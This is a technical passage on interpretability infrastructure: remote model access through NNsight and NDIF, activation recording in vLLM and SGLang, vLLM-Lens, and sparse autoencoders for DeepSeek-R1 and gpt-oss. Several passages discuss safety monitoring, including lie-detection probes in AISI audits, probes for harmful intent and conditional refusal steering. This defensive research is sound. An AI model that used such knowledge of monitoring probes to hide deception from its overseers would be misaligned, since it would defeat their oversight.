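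getters ⊆ V × A′

setters ⊆ V′ × A

A getter passes a value from the model to the researcher's code. Here it reads the output of layer 5 for "Colosseum". A setter passes a value from the researcher's code back to the model, and here it overwrites the output for "Louvre" before layer 6 receives it. The combined graph must not contain a loop. Layer 30 depends on layer 5, so a researcher who wants to write layer 30's output into layer 5 needs two forward passes.

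When the block ends, NNsight converts the graph to JSON and sends it to NDIF with the prompts. The graph holds instructions and no activations, so it is small. NDIF puts the request in the queue for the chosen model. If the model is split across several GPUs, the first GPU's process receives the request and passes a full copy of the graph to the others.

The forward pass then starts as usual. When it reaches layer 5 of a split model, the GPUs combine their parts of the output, run the researcher's operations on the whole activation, split the result again and continue with layer 6. At the end, NDIF returns only the values marked with save(), here the scores for the next token. It deletes every other intermediate result as soon as no later operation needs it.

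According to the April 2026 guide to NNsight, more recent versions instead compile the block's source code and run it in a separate thread alongside the model. When the code reads the output of layer 5, the thread waits until the model has computed it and then continues with the actual values. The researcher's code looks almost the same, but ordinary Python conditions now work on activations. For example, a researcher can use an `if` statement to change layer 12 only when some value in layer 5 exceeds a threshold.

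### Many users, one copy of the weights

NDIF runs users' requests one at a time on the same loaded weights, giving each its own forward pass. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues call this sequential co-tenancy. They also planned a parallel form, in which the server would combine several users' prompts into one batch and let each user's code access only that user's rows.

Several measures keep users' experiments from affecting each other. An intervention changes the activations of one run and leaves the stored weights alone. The server attaches the user's operations to the model before the run and removes them afterwards, so the next user gets the original model. Users cannot edit the weights directly, so they work with a copy if their experiment needs to change them. For models with restricted access, they also need the developer's permission on Hugging Face.

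Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues contrast this with Garçon, an internal system at Anthropic that lets researchers run arbitrary code inside a model. They consider it unsafe for several users to share a model this way, so each Garçon user needs a separate copy. The intervention graph avoided this problem because the server received a list of known operations. NNsight now compiles and runs the user's own Python code, which weakens that argument because isolating users depends more on how the server restricts their code.

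### Speed

The paper's tests used activation patching on a batch of 32 prompts about who gives something to whom, a standard task for this method. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues first ran NNsight on a local node with four H100s and compared it with three other libraries, baukit, pyvene and TransformerLens. On Llama 3.1 8B, all four took between 0.33 and 0.35 seconds per batch, so NNsight's extra machinery adds little time on models of this size.

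They then compared the local node with NDIF, using Llama 3.1 and OPT, an older family of models from Meta. All times are in seconds.

| Model | Loading, local | Setup, NDIF | Patching, local | Patching, NDIF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT 125M | 0.64 | 0.15 | 0.02 | 0.54 |
| OPT 66B | 23.7 | 0.42 | 1.89 | 2.74 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.99 | 0.52 | 0.33 | 1.00 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 43.6 | 0.70 | 1.99 | 2.37 |

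NDIF saves time because the weights are already loaded. Patching itself was slower over NDIF for every model in the comparison, since the request and results travel over the network. The paper's statement that remote execution is faster from about 3 billion parameters is true only if loading time is included. For the 70B Llama, the local node takes 43 seconds longer to load the model but runs each batch 0.38 seconds faster, so it is faster overall after about 114 batches. A researcher who wants to try a few ideas is better off with NDIF, but one who already has a suitable node and plans thousands of runs is better off running them locally.

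At ordinary text processing, NDIF was about as fast as Petals, a system that spreads a model over volunteers' computers. NDIF was much faster at patching because it changes the activations on the server, while Petals has to send them to the user's computer and back in the middle of the forward pass.

Queues matter more in practice than network delays. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues simulated 1 to 100 users, each requesting the output of a random layer of Llama 3.1 8B with prompts of up to 24 tokens. The median response time rose roughly in proportion to the number of users, as expected if requests are processed one at a time. These were very small requests to a small model, and the largest model in any of the timing tests was the 70B Llama. The paper reports no times for Llama 3.1 405B or for any mixture-of-experts model, where gathering activations from many GPUs could add more delay.

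### Which models researchers study

Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues built NDIF because they believed that interpretability research was falling behind the models. To test this, they took the 411 works cited in a 2024 survey of the field and kept the 184 that ran experiments on the internals of open-weight transformers. For each paper, they recorded the largest model it studied and that model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge on which random guessing scores 25%.

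Of the papers published since February 2023, 60.6% studied only models that scored below 40% on MMLU. The size gap also grew. In 2019 and 2020, the median newly released open-weight model was 2.7 times as large as the median model in the papers, and by 2024 it was 10.3 times as large. The sample comes from the references of a single survey, and some older models' MMLU scores are estimated from their size, but the gap is too wide for either problem to explain it.

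The reason for the gap is less clear. The paper attributes it at least partly to the cost and difficulty of running large models, on the evidence that many researchers kept using weak models after better ones had become available. Even with free access to a large model, a small one can also be the right choice for an experiment that needs millions of runs or a study that builds on earlier work with the same model.

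The survey ends in 2024, so it can't show whether NDIF has narrowed the gap. NDIF counts more than 110 published papers that used NDIF or NNsight. This count is weak evidence of how many papers studied large models, because NNsight also runs on a laptop with a small model. A later section covers findings from Llama 3.1 405B.

### What NDIF is less suited to

A single large job can block a shared model for hours. Patching every layer at every position of a 1,000-token prompt in Llama 3.1 405B takes 126,000 forward passes and about 10²⁰ operations. At 40% of peak speed, the job would occupy the whole H200 node for nearly nine hours. Attribution patching, which NNsight supports, would take about a second of computation for the same prompt.

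The team has made waiting less disruptive for smaller experiments. Researchers can combine several forward passes into a session, which NDIF treats as one request, so they queue only once and later passes can use activations from earlier ones. They can also submit a job, continue working and collect the result later. Since January 2026, NNsight has shown whether a job is queued or running and for how long, according to NNsight's *Releases* (2026).

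Bulk recording is a poor fit for NDIF because users have to download the results. Recording one layer over 3 billion tokens produces 43 TB of data for either DeepSeek-R1 or Kimi K2. At 60 MB per second, the network speed in the Petals test, the download would take eight days. A 1.7 GB probing dataset, like the one in the previous section, would take half a minute. Bau also proposed limiting outgoing data for closed models, so that nobody could copy their weights through the service.

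The alternative is to train on the server and download only the finished probe or adapter. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues give example code for this, including a linear probe for Llama 3.1 405B and a small set of extra trainable weights for the 70B model. This works for small jobs, but training an SAE would again hold up other users. Running 3 billion tokens through DeepSeek-R1 would occupy the whole node for about 19 hours, before any training of the SAE itself.

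Remote code is also harder to debug, because a mistake may appear only after the job has waited in the queue. For example, the paper's probe for the 405B model is mistakenly set up for activations with 4,096 numbers, the width of the 8B Llama, but the 405B model's have 16,384. NNsight's scan mode can catch such errors beforehand by running the experiment on placeholders that have the right shapes but no data. Print statements now work in remote jobs as well, and error messages point to the line that the researcher wrote.

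Some pitfalls remain. Code must request layers in the order the model runs them. If it requests layer 5 before layer 2, the job fails or hangs because layer 2 has already run. If a loop over generated tokens has no fixed end, NNsight skips all the code after it and gives only a warning. A list created before the remote block stays empty even if code inside the block appends to it.

Two further tools reduce the code that researchers have to write. Model families use different names for the same parts. For example, GPT-2's layers are at `transformer.h` and Llama's are at `model.layers`. The team's 2026 poster *NDIF* presents nnterp, which standardises interpretability methods across architectures so that a researcher can repeat an analysis on another model. It also presents Workbench, a website for exploring models without programming.

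NNsight's standard version runs models through Hugging Face's transformers library, which is flexible but slow at generating long texts. In December 2025 the team released a version rebuilt for the inference engine vLLM that can split a model across several GPUs. This version suits recording and steering better than attribution patching, which needs gradients. It was still slow in version 0.6.3, taking 10.6 times as long as a rival tool in the *vLLM-Lens* benchmark, but a faster version was in development.

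## Recording activations inside inference engines: Kimi K2 Thinking and vLLM-Lens

Companies that serve a model to many users run it with an inference engine such as vLLM or SGLang, and rarely with Hugging Face's transformers library, which NNsight's standard version is built on. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) compares transformers and vLLM on one H100, with Qwen3-8B answering 256 school maths problems in at most 256 tokens each. Transformers produced 24 tokens per second with one problem at a time and 654 with 32 at once, while vLLM produced 13,392. vLLM chose its own batch sizes, so larger batches may explain part of its 20-fold lead over the batched transformers run.

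A researcher who wants activations for billions of tokens needs this kind of speed. But engines achieve it by rearranging the computation, which breaks the usual way of recording activations.

### Why ordinary hooks fail

The usual way is a PyTorch hook, a function that runs every time a chosen part of the model finishes. This one saves the output of layer 30:

```
def save(module, inputs, output):
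    recording.append(output.cpu())      # copy to ordinary memory

layer[30].register_forward_hook(save)
```

In transformers, `output` has a separate block for each prompt, with one row per token, so the researcher can match every activation to its token. The same code has several problems in an inference engine.

One difficulty is that the engine merges requests. Under continuous batching, it assembles a new batch for every forward pass and joins the tokens of all requests into one list. Suppose request A has five tokens, B has three, and C is halfway through its answer and needs only its next token. With Kimi K2, the hook receives a table of 9 rows by 7,168 columns. Rows 0 to 4 belong to A, rows 5 to 7 to B and row 8 to C, but the table doesn't record this.

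The engine also splits long prompts into chunks. With a limit of 4,096 tokens per chunk, it processes a 10,000-token document in three passes, and the hook runs on each pass, possibly with other requests' tokens mixed in. If two prompts begin with the same text, the engine can reuse the attention cache from the first and skip those tokens in the second, so they never reach the hook. *Language Model Security Modules* (2026), a paper on blocking harmful requests by reading activations, avoids this problem by using only the activations at the last token of each prompt, which vLLM always computes. That is enough for a safety filter, but a researcher who needs activations for every token has to turn off cache reuse.

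Tensor parallelism causes a different problem, because a layer's output is complete only after the GPUs combine their partial results. On eight GPUs, a hook saves eight partial results if it runs before this step and eight identical copies of the full output if it runs after.

Inference engines may also store the residual stream in parts. vLLM keeps a layer's latest output and the running total that preceded it in separate tensors. The steering code in *VERS* (2026) therefore edits their sum, and in mixture-of-experts layers it does so only after vLLM has combined the experts' outputs. A hook that saved only one of the tensors would record plausible values that are not the residual stream.

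The hardest obstacle is the CUDA graph. A GPU runs a model as a long series of kernels, and normally the CPU launches each one. As *Breaking the Ice* (2026) explains, vLLM does a trial pass at start-up and records the kernels in a separate graph for each batch size. The GPU can then replay the whole graph without waiting for the CPU. *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited* (2026) found that this cut 3 milliseconds from each step, about a fifth of the total, for a single request to Qwen2.5-7B on an H100. But replaying the graph doesn't run any Python code, so it skips the hook.

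A researcher can switch the graphs off and accept the slower speed, but the `.cpu()` call in the code above still makes the GPU wait until the copy is complete. *Enabling Performant and Flexible Model-Internal Observability for LLM Inference* (Yu, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) measured the combined effect on models with 4 to 14 billion parameters, using an early version of IBM's vLLM Hook, a plug-in that copied activations this way and prevented graph replay. At only one request per second, the plug-in raised the median wait for the first token from 12–34 milliseconds to 152–252 milliseconds.

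### Reading a prompt and generating an answer

How much these problems matter depends on whether the engine is in its prefill or decode phase. During prefill, it processes the prompt, handling many tokens in one pass. During decode, it generates the answer one token per pass for each request, because each token depends on the one before it.

Prefill is much faster per token than decode because the GPUs fetch the weights from memory for every pass, and a prefill pass covers many tokens. When Kimi K2 decodes a single answer at 4 bits per parameter, the GPUs fetch about 16 GB of active weights for each token. A prefill pass over 1,000 tokens uses nearly all the experts, so they fetch about 520 GB, or about 0.5 GB per token. Prefill is therefore limited mainly by how fast the GPUs calculate, and decode by how fast they read memory. Decoding many answers in one batch narrows the gap. CUDA graphs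 help mostly with decode, where each pass is short and launching kernels takes up a larger share of the time.

Prefill is usually enough for recording activations, because a token's activations depend only on that token and the ones before it. If a researcher saves the model's finished answers and feeds them back as prompts, the model computes the same activations as when it wrote them, apart from small rounding differences. Steering an answer, however, requires decode, because each change affects which tokens come next.

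### Goodfire's recording from Kimi K2 Thinking

Goodfire's post *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale* (Michael Anderson, Michael Byun and Tucker Fross, 25 February 2026) describes recording activations in this way from Kimi K2 Thinking, the reasoning version of Kimi K2. Goodfire wanted to train an SAE on the model and estimated that it needed billions of tokens, whereas tens of millions can be enough for a small model.

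Goodfire modified SGLang, which it expected to need fewer changes than vLLM. To keep the work manageable, it used the engine only to process existing texts, so it could do without CUDA graphs. It also saved the residual stream within a layer right after the GPUs combined their parts of the feed-forward output, so it had no fragments to reassemble.

An activation then passes through four stages on its way to disk:

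1. The GPU copies it into a staging buffer in its own memory. This is fast because the data stays on the GPU, and the buffer comes from memory that Goodfire reserved in advance. The forward pass continues immediately.
2. The engine adds a small record to a queue. The record holds a reference to the copy, details of which tokens it covers, and a signal that shows when the copy is complete.
3. A separate thread on the CPU waits for this signal and moves the activation into pinned memory. The operating system can't move or swap out pinned memory, so the GPU can transfer data into it directly.
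4. Another thread separates the mixed batch into its original texts, labels each piece, compresses it and writes it to disk.

The labels are what make the recording usable. For example, suppose the engine reads in chunks of 4,096 tokens and a document's second chunk begins at row 300 of a mixed batch. The activation in row 1,204 then belongs to position

1,204 − 300 + 4,096 = 5,000

of the document. The thread that writes to disk does this calculation for every piece and stores the text's ID, the token offset and the chunk number. It also has to know which phase the engine is in, because SGLang uses some of the same field names for different quantities in prefill and decode. A mistake here would cause no error message. It would attach activations to the wrong words, and the SAE's features would then appear to respond to unrelated text.

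### Checking the numbers

Goodfire recorded activations from one layer for 3 billion tokens, about half the length of the English Wikipedia. The compressed data took up about 33 TB, roughly a quarter less than the 43 TB it would have taken up uncompressed at 16 bits per number.

One node with eight GPUs processed 14,000 tokens per second. At that rate, 3 billion tokens take 59.5 hours on one node and just under six hours on ten, which matches Goodfire's figure. At a naive rate of 100 tokens per second, they would take 347 days, slightly less than the "over a year" Goodfire claims. A more useful comparison is with a simpler method on the same ten nodes, which Goodfire estimates would need close to a week. That is about 500 tokens per second per node, so the modified engine was nearly 30 times as fast.

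The run used about 476 GPU-hours, 3.5 times the estimate in the cost section. Goodfire doesn't name its GPUs, but if they were H100s or H200s, they ran at about 11% of their peak 16-bit speed, while the estimate assumed 40%. At $43.20 an hour for an H200 node, the recording would cost about $2,600 rather than $730. Many research groups could still afford this, but the result suggests that other estimates for models of this kind should also assume closer to 10%. The post doesn't give the engine's speed without recording, so it is unclear how much of the shortfall comes from saving the activations.

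The transfer was probably not the bottleneck. At 14,000 tokens per second, one layer of Kimi K2 produces about 0.2 GB of activations per second on each node, while the link between a GPU and the CPU can carry tens of gigabytes per second. All 61 layers would produce 12 GB per second. The link could perhaps still handle that, but most disks could not.

### What the SAE and the steering showed

Goodfire trained an SAE on the recorded activations and used its features to steer the model. The post gives examples of the features and of steering that changes the model's chain of thought, the reasoning text it writes before its answer. Users could turn features up or down while the model was still reasoning.

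Goodfire's Mark Bissell and Myra Deng had demonstrated this before the post appeared, steering Kimi K2 live in *The First Mechanistic Interpretability Frontier Lab*, a Latent Space podcast episode of 6 February 2026. According to Latent Space, a language model had labelled the SAE's features, and the guests turned on a "Gen-Z slang" feature across several layers while Kimi K2 continued to use its tools. The blog post describes activations from only one layer, so Goodfire had either trained more SAEs or added one layer's direction at several others.

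The demonstration shows that recording, training and steering can all work on a model with a trillion parameters. It is much weaker evidence about the SAE's quality, because the post gives no quantitative evaluation. The post doesn't report how accurately the SAE reconstructs activations, how many features it has, or what share of them people can interpret. It also doesn't compare the results with steering along random directions or count how often steering damages the model's answers. A slang feature is also an easy case, since anyone can easily see whether the style has changed. It is much harder to judge whether a feature for deception or uncertainty works as its label suggests.

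Goodfire stresses that its steering changed the chain of thought, and claims that prompting generally changes only a model's outputs. This overstates the contrast, because the chain of thought also depends on the prompt. A fair test would compare the steered model with one prompted to reason in slang.

Outside researchers can't easily fill these gaps, because the post doesn't offer the SAE for download. Goodfire did release the two DeepSeek-R1 SAEs it describes in *under the hood of a reasoning model*, which a later section covers. On the podcast, Bissell and Deng discussed cases in which SAE features were worse than simple probes on raw activations at detecting hallucinations, harmful intent and personal data, which is a reason for caution about SAEs in general.

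### vLLM-Lens: different operations in one batch

Goodfire built its system for one large recording. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, needed a system for audits, in which its researchers might question a model, run probes on its answers and steer it in the same afternoon. They commonly generated the answers with vLLM and then reloaded the model in transformers to study its activations, which was slow. They also wanted to study models as large as GLM-5.

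In April 2026 AISI released *vLLM-Lens*, a plug-in by Alan Cooney that adds recording and steering to vLLM. Researchers attach instructions to each request. One request might record the residual stream at layer 21, another might apply a steering vector at a chosen strength to a list of layers, and a third might be an ordinary question. vLLM still processes all three together.

This works because vLLM keeps track of where each request begins and ends in the merged batch. In the earlier example with requests A, B and C, the boundaries are 0, 5, 8 and 9. If A asks for a recording and B for steering, the plug-in does roughly this:

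```
start = [0, 5, 8, 9]           # A: rows 0-4, B: rows 5-7, C: row 8

at layer 21:  save(h[0:5])                   # A only
at layer 30:  h[5:8] = h[5:8] + alpha * v    # B only
```

Request C goes through unchanged. On the next pass the batch may have different members, so the plug-in reads the new boundaries.

With tensor parallelism, all the GPUs hold identical copies of the residual stream after each exchange, so the plug-in records from only one. But it must add the steering vector on every GPU, because otherwise they would continue from different versions of the same activation and their combined results would be wrong. The plug-in then compresses the recorded activations without loss, keeps them in ordinary memory and returns them with the answer. vLLM sometimes computes a few tokens beyond the end of an answer, so the plug-in also removes the activations for those tokens.

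vLLM-Lens connects to Inspect, AISI's software for running tests on models, so a lie-detection probe can score the same answers that a behavioural test does. It also supports activation oracles, which are models trained to answer questions in words about an activation inserted into their prompt. For this, the researcher specifies the position at which the plug-in should insert the activation.

### How fast vLLM-Lens is

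AISI's developers compared vLLM-Lens with other tools on OPT-30B. Each tool generated 1,000 answers to prompts from Alpaca, a set of everyday instructions, and recorded the residual stream at one layer for every token.

| Tool | Time relative to vLLM-Lens |
|---|---|
| vLLM-Lens | 1.0 |
| transformers with hooks | 8.1 |
| NNsight on vLLM (version 0.6.3) | 10.6 |
| TransformerLens | 44.8 |

vLLM-Lens was about 20% slower than vLLM without any recording. It still relies on PyTorch hooks, so part of that loss may come from running without CUDA graphs.

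The developers caution that the benchmark may favour vLLM-Lens because they ran it on Isambard, the UK computing cluster on which they had tuned the tool. In a provisional test, the faster NNsight version then in development matched vLLM-Lens on one GPU but took 1.9 times as long on four. They did not test NNsight's remote service. However, they think the benchmark understates the advantage of vLLM-Lens in real audits, where a single batch may combine steering, probing and ordinary questions.

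The comparison also depends on memory. At 16 bits, OPT-30B's weights take up 60 GB, which leaves limited room for anything else on one GPU. For transformers, TransformerLens and standard NNsight, the developers started with a batch size of 512 and halved it until the run fit in memory. vLLM manages memory more efficiently and adjusts the batch as it runs. A smaller model would leave more memory free for every tool, and the gap might be narrower.

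A second test ran three lie-detection probes on 371 role-playing conversations, using larger models spread over nodes with four H100s each. The last column shows the cost at Nebius's price of $4.50 per GPU-hour.

| Model | Parameters | Nodes | H100s | Time (min:s) | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 27B | 1 | 2 | 1:58 | $0.30 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 120B | 1 | 4 | 1:56 | $0.60 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 671B | 4 | 16 | 3:22 | $4.00 |
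| GLM-5 (8-bit) | 745B | 5 | 20 | 5:43 | $8.60 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 1,000B | 4 | 16 | 4:26 | $5.30 |

Once the model is loaded, a probe evaluation on a trillion-parameter model thus takes less than five minutes and costs a few dollars. Kimi K2.5 must have run at reduced precision, because its 16-bit weights would not fit on 16 H100s. It finished sooner than GLM-5, which has fewer total parameters but more active parameters and more layers. The two models also ran on different numbers of nodes, so the table can't show which of these differences explains the gap in speed.

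These times show that vLLM-Lens works at this scale, but they don't show how much faster it is than the alternatives. NNsight's vLLM version ran out of memory when the developers tried to run it across several nodes. They also give no times for plain vLLM on the same task, so the 20% overhead figure applies only to OPT-30B.

The main limitation of vLLM-Lens is that it reads and changes only the residual stream. To study attention patterns, the router's scores or the output of one expert, a researcher has to add hooks to the source code. AISI's developers say that coding agents can do this fairly easily, and recommend NNsight or TransformerLens to people who need more flexibility from the start.

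### Recording inside the CUDA graph

Several newer tools keep the CUDA graphs and record activations within them. Python hooks can't run during a replay, so these tools copy activations with a GPU operation that the engine captures as part of the graph. The copy must always go to the same memory address because a replay repeats every operation exactly.

Yu and colleagues built their library, DMI-Lib, on this idea. Its recording points copy activations to a buffer on the GPU, and a separate thread moves them to the CPU, much as in Goodfire's system. They tested it with the transformers library on Qwen3 and Llama models of up to 14 billion parameters. Saving seven activations in every layer added an average overhead of 3.6% with DMI-Lib, compared with 47% with PyTorch hooks and 62% with NNsight. They also ran Qwen3-14B split across four GPUs. Each GPU labels and saves its part of the activations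 so that the researcher can combine the parts later.

The speed of the link between GPU and CPU limits every design. When DMI-Lib saved activations from all 325 available points during prefill, including attention patterns, the overhead rose to between 575% and 726%. A larger buffer only delayed the slowdown. Users can let the library drop some requests from the recording to keep the model running at full speed. That may be acceptable for training an SAE, which requires a large sample rather than every token, but a study of one particular transcript requires the complete record.

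Recording can also change the model's computation slightly. An engine often merges neighbouring operations and keeps the intermediate result at high precision. Saving that result requires writing it to memory at 16 bits, which rounds it. On Qwen3-0.6B, Yu and colleagues found that recording the residual stream left the output bit-for-bit identical, but recording the attention queries and keys changed it slightly. Even small differences could change which experts run in a mixture-of-experts model, as quantisation can.

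IBM has since rebuilt vLLM Hook. *vLLM Hook v1* (Ko, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes a version that puts its recording and steering operations into the CUDA graphs by default, with ordinary hooks as an alternative. The new version can also save queries and keys, from which researchers can recompute the attention of selected heads. The poor result that Yu and colleagues measured no longer describes the current version, but the November report gives no figures to replace it, claiming only a small loss of speed during decode.

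Conditions are harder to put in a graph, because a replay can't skip operations. *OrigaMI* (Blum, Silberstein and David, 2026) gives the example of steering a model towards refusal only when a request looks harmful. The system compares each token's activation at layer 12 with a stored vector and writes the result, yes or no, to the GPU's memory. The operations at layers 15 to 23 always run, but they add the refusal vector only where the result was yes.

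Attention scores need a different solution. Engines compute attention in blocks and discard the scores of each block as they go, so the full table of scores never exists in the GPU's main memory. The final score of token c is

exp(s_c) / (exp(s₁) + exp(s₂) + … + exp(s_n))

and the engine knows the whole sum only after the last block. Blum and colleagues keep every token whose share of the sum so far is above a chosen threshold. Later blocks can only add to the sum, so a token's share can only fall. Any token that ends above the threshold must therefore have been above it when the engine first reached it, and the system loses none of them. After the last block it removes the tokens that have dropped below. The result is an exact list of the large scores, without the cost of storing all the small ones.

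On 31 August 2026, Johnny Lin of Neuronpedia, a website for exploring the features of language models, released a broader tool called interp-engine (Lin, 2026, *Introducing*). It runs on vLLM by default and gives access to 34 standard places in a model. It also handles DeepSeek-V4's parallel residual streams. Lin reports more than 40 times the throughput of the transformers library on V4-Flash. The gain in his video comparison was about sevenfold, so such figures depend heavily on the task. Both figures come from the tool's own developer.

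Lin also compared the activations of more than 50 models with those from transformers and other interpretability tools, and found several cases where another tool was wrong.

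## Feature dictionaries for DeepSeek-R1, gpt-oss and Qwen

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that learns a dictionary of features from a model's recorded activations. Goodfire hasn't released the SAE it trained on Kimi K2 Thinking, but in April 2025 it published two for DeepSeek-R1, which seems to be the largest model with a public dictionary. The public dictionaries for gpt-oss and Qwen cover far smaller models.

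### The objective

An SAE takes an activation x, which for R1 has 7,168 numbers. Its encoder computes a score for each feature in the dictionary:

z = W_enc x + b_enc

A sparsity rule then sets most of these scores to zero, which gives the feature activations a. In its work on Llama 3, Goodfire used the simplest rule, ReLU, which keeps positive scores and replaces negative ones with zero. The top-k rule keeps only the k highest scores. With k = 2, scores of 3.1, 0.2, 1.4 and −0.5 become 3.1, 0, 1.4 and 0. The decoder rebuilds the activation from what remains:

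x̂ = W_dec a + b_dec

Each column of W_dec is the direction of one feature. Training adjusts both matrices and both b vectors to bring the reconstruction x̂ close to x. With ReLU, the loss usually includes a penalty on activity, weighted by λ:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(a₁ + a₂ + … + aₙ)

Training could lower this penalty by halving every activation and doubling the length of every direction, which would not make the activations any sparser. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024) prevents this by fixing the length of each direction at 1.

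The top-k rule enforces sparsity directly, so it needs no penalty. But some features may never reach the top k, so they never get trained. *Qwen-Scope* (2026), a report by Alibaba's Qwen team on its SAEs for Qwen models, adds a second loss term with a weight of 1/32 to reduce the number of these dead features. By the end of training, almost all of the team's SAEs had a negligible number of dead features.

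### Measuring a dictionary

The usual measure of reconstruction error is the fraction of variance unexplained:

FVU = Σ‖x − x̂‖² / Σ‖x − x̄‖²

Here x̄ is the average activation. An FVU of 0 means the reconstruction is perfect, and an FVU of 1 means it is no better than always outputting the average. FVU is hard to interpret without L0, the average number of features active per token, because an SAE that uses more features can reconstruct activations more accurately. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) measured two Gemma Scope SAEs with 16,000 features each on the same layer of Gemma-2-2B. One had an L0 of 38 and an FVU of 0.23, and the other had an L0 of 76 and an FVU of 0.19.

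A few extreme tokens can distort this measure. Suppose one token in a thousand has an activation 100 times as long as the others. Its squared length is 10,000 times theirs, so it accounts for about 91% of the total. An SAE that reconstructed only this token and output the average for everything else would have an FVU of about 0.09, which looks excellent. The Qwen team therefore removes extremely long activations before training. These activations occurred most often in Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-8B, especially on the first token of a text. Gemma Scope also leaves out start tokens, and its FVU rose only from 0.226 to 0.238 when *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* recalculated the error to discount massive activations.

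A low error is not enough if the missing part is what the model needs. Researchers therefore splice the reconstruction back into the model in place of the real activation and measure how much worse the model predicts the next token. They often report this as

loss recovered = (L_zero − L_splice) / (L_zero − L_original)

where L_zero is the loss when zeros replace the activation. This ratio can flatter an SAE. Suppose the original loss is 2.0, the loss with zeros is 12.0 and the loss with the reconstruction is 2.4. The SAE has recovered 96%, but the added loss of 0.4 raises the model's perplexity by 49%, about as much as the crude 4-bit rounding that Duan applied to Gemma-2-2B.

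Neither measure shows whether people can understand the features. To test this, researchers have a language model read the passages in which a feature is most active and write a short label. A model then uses the label to predict where the feature will be active in other text, and the score is how often its predictions are correct. This method can check thousands of features, but a label based on the strongest examples may be wrong for the weaker ones. *Adaptive Sparse Allocation with Mutual Choice & Feature Choice Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) reports all these measures for GPT-2 small, along with the share of dead features.

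### What Goodfire released for DeepSeek-R1

Both of Goodfire's SAEs appear to take their input from the residual stream at layer 37 of R1's 61, judging by the repository name, DeepSeek-R1-SAE-l37. Goodfire trained one on R1's activations from the company's own collection of reasoning texts and the other on activations from OpenR1-Math, a large public dataset of mathematical reasoning. It also published its collection, presumably as the dataset r1-collect, which has 27,300 rows on Hugging Face.

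Goodfire's announcement doesn't give the size of the dictionaries or the number of training tokens. The highest feature number it mentions is 24,186, so the general-reasoning dictionary has at least that many features, more than three times the width of R1's residual stream.

Few researchers can run R1, so Goodfire also published databases of the texts that activate each feature most strongly. Anyone can browse these on an ordinary computer. The first upload of the general-reasoning SAE was faulty, and Goodfire replaced it on 17 April, so results from earlier downloads are unreliable.

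Goodfire calls these the first public SAEs for a true reasoning model and for any model of this size. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) had already described SAEs for GPT-4, but outsiders can't test them on the model because OpenAI has never released its weights.

In its announcement, Goodfire presents five selected features from the general-reasoning SAE and says that many features correspond to behaviours central to reasoning models. The main example is backtracking, in which R1 abandons one line of reasoning and tries another. The steering examples use two more features, labelled "Division" and "Answer Quickly". Goodfire reports no reconstruction error, loss recovered or labelling score for either SAE. These few examples show that the dictionary contains some interpretable features, but not how common they are.

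### Two surprises in steering R1

Goodfire normally steers a model by adding a feature's direction from the first token of the response. This failed with R1, where steering worked only if it began after the model had written an opening such as "Okay, so the user has asked a question about…". In one example, the prompt asks for 1,024 times 2, and Goodfire uses the "Division" feature to change the operation to division.

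Goodfire also found attention sinks, tokens that receive a great deal of attention from later tokens, near the end of this opening. It identified them by their unusually strong activations. In other models, it had seen them at the very start of the response. The active features also differed markedly between the prompt, the reasoning and the final answer, and those in the "Okay" opening resembled those in the prompt.

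Goodfire hypothesizes that R1 treats its opening phrase as part of the prompt because the phrase was so common in training. More than 95% of R1's English reasoning texts begin with "Okay,". The location of the sinks is consistent with this hypothesis, but also with the simpler explanation that adding a vector at the sinks disrupts how the model reads the rest of the text, since later tokens attend heavily to them. A researcher could distinguish between these explanations by leaving only the sink tokens unsteered, or by making R1 begin its reasoning with different words.

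The other surprise was how R1 responded to stronger steering. As steering strength increases, most models become fixated on the feature's subject and then incoherent. With some features, R1 first changed its behaviour as intended, then returned to its original behaviour, and became incoherent only at still higher strengths. In one example, Goodfire used the "Answer Quickly" feature to shorten R1's reasoning about the meaning of life.

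Goodfire suggests that R1 implicitly detects that its activations are in a confused state and corrects for it, much as it backtracks from a failed calculation. If this were true of reasoning models in general, steering them away from dishonesty, for example, could fail when a developer increased the steering strength as a precaution. But Goodfire tested neither explanation, and it presents both effects as early insights, saying that it hasn't systematically studied how often they occur or why.

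The comparison with other models is also weak. Goodfire's earlier public SAEs were for Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B, which are dense, far smaller and not trained as reasoning models, so any of these differences could explain why R1 reverts under strong steering. DeepSeek-V3 would be a better comparison because it has the same architecture and size as R1 but lacks the reasoning training. If V3 also reverted under strong steering, the self-correction explanation would be much less convincing.

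No published study seems to have used the released SAEs to settle this. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), a survey, lists Goodfire's announcement among its references. The computing power required is a likely reason for the lack of follow-up. The SAE itself is small, but steering with it means running all of R1.

Researchers have made more measurable progress on R1 with probes. *Reasoning Theater* (2026) trained probes to predict R1's final answer to multiple-choice questions from its activations. On MMLU-Redux, a set of general-knowledge questions, the answer became readable rather suddenly at layer 20 and stayed readable up to layer 60. The best probes scored well above the chance rate of 28% before R1 had begun to reason. On GPQA-Diamond, a harder set, the answer became readable much more gradually, which suggests that R1 was still working it out.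 Goodfire trained its SAEs on layer 37, well inside the range from layer 20 to layer 60, so researchers could in principle use the dictionaries to find which features carry the early answer.

### Dictionaries for gpt-oss

OpenAI's gpt-oss comes in two sizes, and the public SAEs are for the smaller, gpt-oss-20b. In September 2025, Andy Arditi published a set for the residual stream with 131,000 features per dictionary, which readers can browse on Neuronpedia's *GPT-OSS-20B* page. These SAEs use BatchTopK, which applies the top-k limit to a whole batch of tokens rather than to each token, so complex tokens can have more than k features and simple ones fewer. Goodfire also has an SAE for layer 15 of gpt-oss-20b, made for a hackathon in August 2025.

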